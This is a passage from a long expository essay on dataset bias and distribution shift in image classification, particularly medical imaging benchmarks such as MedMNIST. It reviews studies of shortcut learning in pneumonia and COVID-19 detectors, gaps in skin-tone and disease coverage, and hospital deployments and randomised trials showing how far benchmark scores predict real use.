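The lowest figure in each row is from *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation* (2016), and the highest is from *Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Ushiku and Harada, 2017). The 60.3% is from *Generate To Adapt* (2017). The networks and training settings differed, but accuracy dropped sharply in every experiment. A program that always answers "1" would be more accurate than the network that scored 16.2%.

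Training on MNIST and testing on SVHN is harder than the reverse. SVHN's house numbers come in many typefaces and colours, and some are not very different from MNIST's white digits on a black background. MNIST's training images, however, include no coloured backgrounds or parts of neighbouring digits.

The two datasets differ in so many ways that this comparison can't show which difference matters most. A test on MNIST-M, which blends colour photographs into MNIST digits, is closer to a controlled experiment. In *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation*, a network trained on ordinary MNIST classified only 52.2% of these digits correctly. The handwriting was the same, so changes in colour and background alone can cause much of the drop in accuracy.

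Researchers can recover much of the loss with unlabelled images from the new source, an approach called domain adaptation. Saito and colleagues had two classifiers label the new images and kept a label only if both agreed and at least one was very confident. They then trained a third classifier on these labels. *Generate To Adapt*, which uses a different method, raised accuracy on MNIST from 60.3% to 92.4% when the labelled training images came from SVHN. Adapting from MNIST to SVHN was much harder, and *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) lists it as a failure of its own method.

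A validation score from the old source is also a poor way to choose settings for the new one. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that the model with the lowest estimated error on SVHN did poorly on MNIST. Model rankings stayed stable on new ImageNet images, but they may not after a change this large.

### Name that dataset

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that a classifier could identify which dataset an image came from with high accuracy, and that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) calls their paper a "wake-up call" for the field.

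Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with six much larger datasets that researchers had meant to be diverse. They trained a network on a million images from each of three datasets to identify which dataset an image came from, then tested it on new images. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 combinations of three datasets, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the first combination.

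The network might have memorised its training images, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. As the number of images grew, the network soon failed even on the training set, because it could succeed only by memorising each image. With the real collections, training on more images improved accuracy on new images. The network had therefore learned real differences between the collections.

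High accuracy proves that the collections differ systematically, but not that the difference matters for another task. The network might tell them apart by the subjects of the photographs, or by something trivial such as how a website compresses its files. To find out whether a difference hurts performance, researchers have to train a model on one collection and test it on another, as with MNIST and SVHN.

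High accuracy also does not show which collection represents the world more closely, or whether any of them treats groups of people unfairly. Liu and He distinguish such social bias from the differences they measured. For example, a collection of only indoor furniture has little social bias but covers very little of the world.

Low accuracy would not prove that collections are free of bias either. The group of collections with the lowest accuracy, 62.8%, included two taken from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. These two may be hard to tell apart partly because they lack the same things.

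Researchers have since applied the test to medical data. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) cites a study of 15 public collections of brain scans.

### When artificial changes differ from real ones

Most of the image-quality experiments use software to alter existing images. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked whether such alterations predict how classifiers perform when a hospital uses a different scanner. Using chest X-rays and mammograms, they trained classifiers on images from one scanner, then tested them on real images from other scanners and on images from the original scanner with changed brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur.

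The simple changes predicted the real effects poorly. On mammograms, they predicted almost no loss of accuracy, but the real losses were substantial. On chest X-rays, they underestimated the loss when switching scanners in one direction and missed an improvement in the other. For the best of them, the correlation between predicted and real changes in performance on the X-rays was 0.30, where 1 would be perfect.

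Stammel and colleagues then trained a program to redraw each image as if another scanner had taken it, while keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. This raised the correlation to 0.93. The figure comes from only 18 classifiers, many of which shared a design or training data, so it is less certain than it looks. On mammograms, the redrawn images usually predicted the right direction of change but underestimated its size, especially for one scanner. The program needs training images from the new scanner, so it can't predict results for a scanner nobody has collected images from.

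## Surveys of dataset content and use

Experiments on image quality or source can use only images already collected. To find out which patients, diseases and questions those images leave out, researchers have counted what the datasets contain and how often people use them.

### A survey of 249 medical imaging competitions

In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) surveyed competitions held between 2018 and 2023. They searched three competition websites, including Kaggle, and the websites of the field's main conferences. They report 249 competitions with 458 tasks and 19 types of imaging, although their methods section gives 241 competitions. Two people from a team of thirty coded each competition independently, and a senior researcher compared their answers and settled disagreements. The team used only public websites and papers, so a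 missing detail may mean only that the organisers never published it.

| What the team counted | Most common answers, as a share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Country of the data | United States 70%, China 16%, Germany 13%, Netherlands 10%, United Kingdom 10% |
| Type of imaging | MRI 35%, CT 21%, laparoscopy or endoscopy 13%, tissue under a microscope 11% |
| Type of problem | Segmentation (outlining a structure) 39%, classification 21%, detection 13% |

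South American data appeared in 1.3% of the tasks and African data in 1.0%. North America appeared 15.9 times as often as it would have in proportion to its population, and Africa about a tenth as often. A task with data from several continents counts in full for each, which raises all these ratios, including Africa's.

The mix of imaging types in competitions also differs from that in medical practice. In 2016, older adults in the United States had 139 MRI scans, 428 CT scans and 495 ultrasound scans per 1,000 people. Among these three types, MRI's share of competition tasks was 4.4 times its share of scans, while ultrasound's share of tasks was about a sixth of its share of scans. The mismatch is probably greater in poorer countries, which have fewer MRI machines. MedMNIST has a different imbalance, with seven of its eighteen datasets coming from CT scans, one from MRI and one from ultrasound.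 All eighteen are classification tasks.

Reinke and colleagues suspect that organisers often choose problems for which data are easy to get. For example, 30% of the tasks concern the brain, probably because large open collections of brain scans already existed.

Organisers made 81% of the datasets public, but 38% required registration and 20% required the organisers' approval. Among the 398 tasks whose licensing the team could interpret, 80% had at least one problem with licensing or access. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes datasets that combine a restrictive licence with compulsory registration, which may be there to protect patients. The 38% of tasks with possible legal breaches are more worrying. For 20% of the tasks, sources gave different licences for the same data, and for 16% the team found no licence at all. MedMNIST's makers were more careful, and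 asked the owners for permission to redistribute images when a source's licence ruled out commercial use.

Documentation often lacked the information readers need to interpret a score. Organisers did not describe the study population for 41% of the tasks, the scanner or other device for 43%, or how they selected cases for 49%. For 74%, they did not report how much the annotators disagreed. They gave the split between men and women for 30% of the tasks and a detailed age distribution for only 5%.

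### How few datasets researchers use

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how machine-learning researchers choose among existing datasets. The study covered 133 research areas, such as face recognition and image generation, using records downloaded in June 2021 from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of papers and the datasets they use.

To measure concentration, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If an area has n datasets, the i-th appears in xᵢ papers and the average is x̄, then

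G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The team multiplied the coefficient by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if all the datasets are equally popular and 1 if every paper uses the same one. For example, if five datasets appear in 17, 2, 2, 2 and 2 papers, the corrected value is 0.60, which was also the median across research areas in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though by less in language research.

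Twelve institutions, mostly Western, supplied the datasets that accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. Each dataset was assigned to the institution of its paper's last author, so this count omits other partners.

Researchers also often borrow datasets made for other tasks. Borrowing accounted for 72% of dataset use in the median computer-vision area, although researchers had created about half of the area's datasets specifically for it. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested on data made for generating images. Borrowing can be sensible, and the catalogue doesn't distinguish between reusing a dataset unchanged and adapting it. MedMNIST's creators adapted existing data. The tissue images in PathMNIST come from a study that predicted cancer survival, and MedMNIST's organ images come from a benchmark for outlining liver tumours.

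*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 5% of computer-vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. This supports the finding that use is concentrated in a few datasets, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same catalogue.

The records that Koch's team used end before MedMNIST v2 came out. MedMNIST had 995 citations by November 2024, which gives some idea of its later popularity, but a paper can cite a dataset without using it. Comparable recent counts for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether use has become more concentrated since 2021.

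### People missing from the images

A benchmark can leave out people, conditions or whole tasks. More clinics could supply photographs of more people, but a model would learn no new diagnoses unless labels for them were added. Adding diagnoses would not teach it to find a lesion or ask about a patient's history.

Skin images provide some of the clearest evidence of which people datasets leave out. Researchers usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), although the scale strictly measures how skin reacts to sunlight. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public collections containing 1,135,082 different images in total. Types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images, compared with an estimated 43.8% of patients who see a dermatologist worldwide. Children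 made up 3.0% of the images, compared with 31.2% of those patients. Nearly all the images came from North America, Western Europe and Australia.

Only about 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type, so most of these figures are estimates from a model the team trained to predict it. On 150 test cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another, which supports the estimates but does not rule out an error of several percentage points. Even if the true share of dark skin were three times as high, it would still be far below 43.8%. The shortage of children has partly innocent causes, since many archives concentrate on skin cancer and consent rules are stricter for children.

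Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, tested whether programs do worse on dark skin. They built a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images from 440 photographs of 390 patients at Stanford's clinics, with a biopsy result for every lesion. For each lesion on dark skin, they looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. They then tested three programs that distinguish benign from malignant lesions, including one they had trained on HAM10000, the source of DermaMNIST. The table shows each program's AUC.

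| Program | Its own test images | All Stanford images | Light skin (I–II) | Dark skin (V–VI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Several factors could explain why each program did much worse on the Stanford images than on its own test images. HAM10000's pictures come from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin, whereas Stanford's staff usually took theirs with a phone from about 15 cm away. The Stanford lesions were also doubtful enough for a doctor to order a biopsy. These factors affect both skin-tone groups, so the gap between light and dark skin is better evidence of a problem with skin tone than the overall drop is. But each group had only about 50 cancers, and the 95% confidence intervals for the HAM10000 program overlap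 (0.63 to 0.79 for light skin and 0.48 to 0.67 for dark).

The gap was clearer in the number of cancers found. DeepDerm detected about 34 of 49 cancers on light skin but only 11 of 48 on dark skin. The HAM10000 program detected only about 4 of the 98 cancers, because the cut-off that worked on its own test images was far too high for these photographs.

Daneshjou and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make a model perform well in every group, but none closed the gap. They concluded that only more diverse training data would help. However, the training images had no skin-tone labels, so the team had to use each image's source as a substitute, which put the methods at a disadvantage.

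MedMNIST takes its images from existing datasets, some of which cover patients at only one or two institutions. DermaMNIST's photographs come from Cliff Rosendahl's skin cancer clinic in Queensland and the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) presented the collection in *The HAM10000 dataset* as a remedy for the small size and lack of diversity of earlier ones, but most of its patients are white. AdrenalMNIST3D comes from 792 patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, and ChestMNIST from one hospital in Maryland. For BreastMNIST, OCTMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, Yang and colleagues cite the source datasets but do not name a hospital or country.

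MedMNIST's files contain no age, sex or ethnicity, so researchers cannot use them alone to check whether a model works equally well across sexes and ages. Some of the source datasets do record age and sex, including ChestX-ray14, the source of ChestMNIST, as *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography* (2024) notes, and HAM10000. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for comparing results between patient groups, reports that 2.4% of HAM10000 comes from people under 20. A researcher who traces the small images back to these sources could compare scores by age and sex. Checking by skin tone would be much harder, because few public images have a recorded skin type.

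### Conditions missing from the labels

DermaMNIST has seven classes, all pigmented growths or similar marks on the skin. It has no classes for eczema, scabies, impetigo or fungal infections, although these are common reasons to see a doctor.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that such missing diseases do more harm than missing skin tones. They trained a ResNet-50 on HAM10000 and a larger set of skin-cancer images, then tested it by linear probing, which trains only a new last layer for each task. Balanced accuracy was 62% on the kinds of lesion the model had learned from. It was 21% on seven broad categories in SCIN, a collection of 6,517 images that mostly show other skin conditions, where guessing gives 14%.

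The new layer was trained on labelled SCIN images, so missing labels don't explain the low score. The ResNet's features hardly separated the new conditions. DINOv3, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, reached 31% with no training in dermatology. Because the ResNet was trained only on cancer images, its features apparently left out details that matter for other skin diseases, although the two networks also differ in design and amount of training data.

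The evidence that skin tone matters less than disease is weaker. On an expanded version of the Stanford photographs, Kunwor and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 18 points between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. But each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and a gap between best and worst is never negative, so chance alone would produce one even if a network worked equally well on every group. The team also measured the effect of skin tone on a two-class task and the effect of disease on a seven-class task, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare.

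In the 2021 Stanford study, disease rarity and skin tone had effects of similar size on the three programs' AUCs. Leaving out uncommon diseases, those with fewer than one case per 10,000 people, raised the AUCs by 0.06 to 0.10, while the gaps between light and dark skin were 0.09 to 0.15. Among common diseases, a skin-tone gap remained for two of the programs but not for ModelDerm, whose training data included Asian as well as white patients and whose AUC was 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. Rarity and skin tone both seem to matter, but the samples are too small to show which matters more.

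More data of the usual kind does little to fill either gap. Gröger and colleagues used their model's features to measure how much each year's new images differed from the existing ones. Researchers released more than a million images between 2017 and 2025, but in most years the new ones were hardly more novel than a random redraw of the old ones. Many of the new images showed melanomas or harmless growths. The range of diagnoses was still growing slowly for light skin but had hardly grown for dark skin. Images of nail diseases and many rare diseases also remained scarce. These results depend on what the model's features capture, so they are better for finding sparse areas than for measuring them exactly.

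### Tasks the benchmarks never set

A model trained on DermaMNIST, like one trained on MNIST, has to assign every image to one of the dataset's classes, even if the photograph shows eczema or healthy skin. PneumoniaMNIST has only the labels "pneumonia" and "normal", so neither is correct for a chest X-ray that shows only a broken rib. ChestMNIST is less restrictive because a model can mark all fourteen findings as absent, but it still can't report a fifteenth. Scores on these benchmarks don't measure whether a model can detect that an image is outside its training, which it would need to do in a clinic.

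MedMNIST also has no tasks that require a model to find anything, whereas more than half of the competition tasks in the 2025 survey involved outlining or detecting something. For FractureMNIST3D, the makers cut out a 64-millimetre cube centred on each already marked rib fracture, and the model only classifies the fracture by type. In practice, the hard part may be noticing a small fracture in a scan of the whole chest, or ruling one out.

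A doctor interprets a scan alongside the patient's age, symptoms and earlier scans. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using 120 neurology cases with brain scans, medical records and notes. In its 200 tasks, a model must rank possible diagnoses, locate a lesion or explain its reasoning. On the easiest level, the best of 16 models ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 30% of cases. Most failures came from faulty reasoning, not from misreading the scans. The score is low partly because the team used baseline models to filter out easy cases. The tested models also date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

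### Did MedMNIST ever claim to be representative?

One defence of MedMNIST is that Yang and colleagues never claimed their lightweight benchmark would represent patients. They use "diverse" to describe its types of image, dataset sizes and tasks, and their warning against clinical use supports this defence. Narrow coverage also does less harm when the aim is only to compare learning methods.

This defence holds only if the method that does better on the sampled patients also does better on everyone else. That may not have been true in the Stanford study, where, among common diseases, the HAM10000 program had a higher AUC than ModelDerm on light skin (0.75 against 0.68) but a lower one on dark skin (0.63 against 0.70). The confidence intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the reversal, but it shows how a test set of mostly light-skinned patients could favour the program that does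 worse on dark skin.

Some papers draw broader conclusions from MedMNIST than its makers did. Jing and colleagues write that models perform at "near-human or even superhuman" levels on benchmarks such as MedMNIST v2, and that such results have created an impression that models are nearly ready for clinical use. They want to correct that impression, but their own comparison with human performance is questionable for MedMNIST, because its makers published no human scores.

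*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* describes its tests on altered MedMNIST images as relevant to deployment and suggests evaluating its network further in clinical systems. But it says that any claim about deployment would first require tests on the actual hardware and in clinical settings.

The reply is therefore a fair defence of MedMNIST's makers, but it doesn't justify using the scores as evidence about patients. Two papers can't show how common that use is. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of the papers that cite MedMNIST and record what each concludes from its scores.

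## Evidence from hospitals and deployed systems

A benchmark score is useful outside research if models that score higher also do a real job better. Few studies have checked this directly. Street View House Numbers is one of the most favourable cases, because its makers built the dataset while also building a working system for Google.

### Reading house numbers for Google's maps

In most countries, few addresses have recorded coordinates, so map services estimate a building's position from its neighbours' and sometimes place it wrongly. A house number in a photograph corrects the position and tells Google which way to turn the view when somebody looks up the address. Netzer and colleagues put their digit classifiers into a system with three stages:

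1. Detection. A detector like the one that supplied SVHN's patches marks the parts of each street panorama that probably contain a house number.
2. Recognition. A second program proposes places to cut the patch into digits. It tries many combinations of cuts from left to right, runs the digit classifier on each piece, and keeps the readings with the best scores. The score also reflects whether the pieces have the proportions of digits in typical typefaces.
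3. Verification. People check the best readings and remove the false ones.

The digit classifier matters a lot in the second stage because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. Its accuracy on single digits is 90.6% with learned K-means features and 85.0% with hand-designed HOG features. If errors are independent and the digits are all separated correctly, it would get 74% and 61% of three-digit house numbers right, so the gap grows from 5.6 points to 13.

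Netzer and colleagues found that the learned features did significantly better than HOG on whole house numbers. They published curves without percentages, so the size of the gain is unclear. One would expect a gain, though, since the test digits came from the kind of photographs that the system has to read.

Even this test was easier than the real task, because the recogniser received patches that fitted the digits closely, whereas the detector's patches are looser. The recogniser still fell far short of human accuracy. Netzer and colleagues also didn't report how many addresses were mapped more accurately as a result.

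### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Medical software often has to work in hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a model does this, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, a group of hospitals in Indiana, and the Maryland hospital whose X-rays are the source of ChestMNIST. The table shows the AUC of the same kind of neural network after training on different sets of X-rays.

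| Trained on | Tested in Maryland | Tested in New York | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| New York | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Maryland and New York networks each did significantly worse on X-rays from the other state than on X-rays from their own. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each AUC there is uncertain by about 0.08, and a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

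The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled Maryland and New York test images, much higher than on either hospital's images alone. The pooled AUC was higher because 34% of the New York X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the Maryland ones. In nearly three-quarters of the positive-negative pairs used to calculate it, the positive X-ray therefore came from New York and the negative one from Maryland. A program can order those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

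A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right about 22,050 of 22,062 Maryland X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 New York ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so even a model built for one hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

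To find out whether the networks exploited such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana, the third site. When New York had a rate of 9.9% and Maryland 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The drop in Indiana could be chance, but the rise of 0.16 on pooled images clearly isn't, and it brought no improvement in Indiana.

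Some of the differences in the first table may come from labelling rather than shortcuts. The software that labelled the New York X-rays marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility, so the hospitals' labels were partly based on different definitions of pneumonia.

### COVID-19 detectors that relied on markings

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned. Like the earlier teams, they took their 408 positive X-rays from an online collection of figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The negative X-rays came from the Maryland hospital's collection, ChestX-ray14. A network could therefore use any difference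 between the two sources to predict the diagnosis.

The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays similarly lost performance on images from the first two sources, although their positive and negative training images all came from one region.

The team considered other explanations for the drop, but simpler networks showed it too. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The team checked this because published figures probably show unusually visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the two tasks might have differed.

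They then edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect.

External validation doesn't always expose a shortcut. The networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex, and could still do so at new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the original and the new hospitals, a network can score well at both partly by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting what a model bases its predictions on, as well as testing it at other hospitals.

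Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the study, told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that new network designs had "a limited impact" on the results, whereas changing the data had a very large one. If so, a benchmark like MedMNIST, which keeps the data fixed and compares networks, leaves out what mattered most here.

None of this shows that the networks harmed patients. Alex DeGrave called clinical use of these models "rare or nonexistent" in an article by the Allen School (2021), his team's department at the University of Washington. Hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

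A model can also perform worse on different data from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on its original test set but 0.67 on a second set, collected over a longer period from 5,893 patients at the same institution.

### A retinal screening system in Thai clinics

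The networks in these studies ran on stored images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. According to the paper, they emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and results took another week or two.

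Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in the clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, a sensible precaution against wrong diagnoses. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

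Accuracy on accepted photographs doesn't count rejected photographs as failures. If a system rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 90% of the rest, only 72% of all photographs get a correct result. RetinaMNIST can't measure this, because a model gets no credit for recognising that a picture is too poor to use.

The visits also showed benefits. Emma Beede said that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and that "with this tool she's unstoppable". Some nurses hoped to improve their own readings by comparing them with the system's, or to use its readings to convince doctors who dismissed their judgement. The study examined how people worked with the system, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses were right.

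Google continued the work with a later study at nine Thai primary care sites, described in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, where the system gave results and referral advice immediately. The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed, so it can't show how well screening works for them. Google now reports more than 600,000 screenings with the model worldwide, which is good evidence that clinics find it usable but weaker evidence that fewer people lose their sight.

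### Two randomised trials from 2026

Randomised trials can show how software affects patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success, the MASAI trial in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University explains that in the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

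The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 per 1,000 with the software and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial therefore supports the claim that the software was no worse on this measure. The headline of The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* goes further by claiming a lower rate. The same article reports clearer gains from earlier analyses, with 44% less reading for radiologists and 29% more cancers found without more false alarms.

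The LungIMPACT trial, by contrast, found that AI did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues used software to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue, as they report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The trial covered X-rays that primary care had requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

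In a trial of AI prioritization for chest X-rays, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) reports that the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups and that diagnosis came no sooner. The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the wait for a CT scan. Even a perfect classifier could have saved only about two days by reordering the queue, because nearly all of the waiting happened at other stages. The trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged, according to UCLH (2026), the hospital that led it.

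These cases can't show how often a high score leads to a useful system, because they are few and not a random sample. Surprising failures attract attention, companies have little reason to report on products they dropped, and hospitals run large trials of software that already looks promising.

These studies also don't isolate the benchmark as the cause of success or failure. Poor lighting and a poor internet connection at a Thai clinic would have hindered a model with a lower laboratory score just as much. In MASAI, the software changed both how many radiologists read a mammogram and what they saw marked on it, and no comparison group used a lower-scoring program. A direct test would randomly assign several models with different scores on one benchmark to clinics and check whether the scores predict patients' outcomes.

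### What "95% accurate on pneumonia" leaves open

Without such tests, a hospital has to rely on argument to judge what a score shows. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a method from psychological testing, where a score supports a conclusion only if further assumptions hold. The user states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

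For a benchmark to guide a decision about use, they require that its metric reflect what right and wrong answers are worth to the user, and that its test resemble the application. Their example is GraphCast, a neural network that beat a leading physical weather model on several key measures of the WeatherBench benchmark. The standard measures often penalise missed storms too lightly and mostly score single predictions, while a company planning its energy supply needs to know how uncertain a forecast is. The scores therefore help the company but are not enough for it to choose a model.

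The usefulness of a benchmark result on medical images depends largely on whether the sample, labels and metric match the intended use. If a company advertises its software as "95% accurate on pneumonia" and a hospital wants to use it for adults in the emergency department, the hospital needs to know whether the test images came from similar patients, how pneumonia was labelled, and whether accuracy is a suitable metric for that use.

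The hospital needs to know whose X-rays the company used to test its system. If they came from PneumoniaMNIST, all the patients were children. If they came from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the results of Zech and colleagues are a reason to expect a lower score at other hospitals. Tests on adults at several other emergency departments, using those departments' own machines, would be much better evidence.

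The 95% measures agreement with the labels, which may be wrong. In Oakden-Rayner's audit, only half of ChestX-ray14's pneumonia labels were right by clinical standards. Even a careful reading of the X-ray isn't a full diagnosis, because doctors also consider the patient's symptoms.

Accuracy depends on the share of patients who are ill. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" would be 98.8% accurate on the Maryland X-rays and 65.8% accurate on the New York ones. A reported "95%" might instead be sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that the software finds. Zech and colleagues set their cut-offs to reach 95% sensitivity. At that setting, their local network in Maryland also flagged about 75% of the patients without pneumonia, and only 1.5% of the patients it flagged had the disease.

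How often a model's alarms are right depends heavily on how many of the patients have the disease. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an accuracy of 98.29%, a sensitivity of 99.29% and a specificity (the share of patients without pneumonia whom the model correctly clears) of 95.87%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test images showed pneumonia. With that mix, about 98% of the model's alarms are right. If only 1.2% of patients had pneumonia, as in Maryland, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 23% of the alarms right, or more than three false alarms for every correct one. The model also had an AUC of 0.98 on a second group of patients, which is an encouraging sign that its performance isn't specific to the first sample.

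A more useful advertisement would state that the software found 95% of doctor-confirmed pneumonias among adults at three emergency departments that supplied no training data. It would also give the share of the software's alarms that were false, so the hospital could work out how many extra X-rays its radiologists would have to check each day. The hospital would still need a trial to find out whether patients recover sooner.
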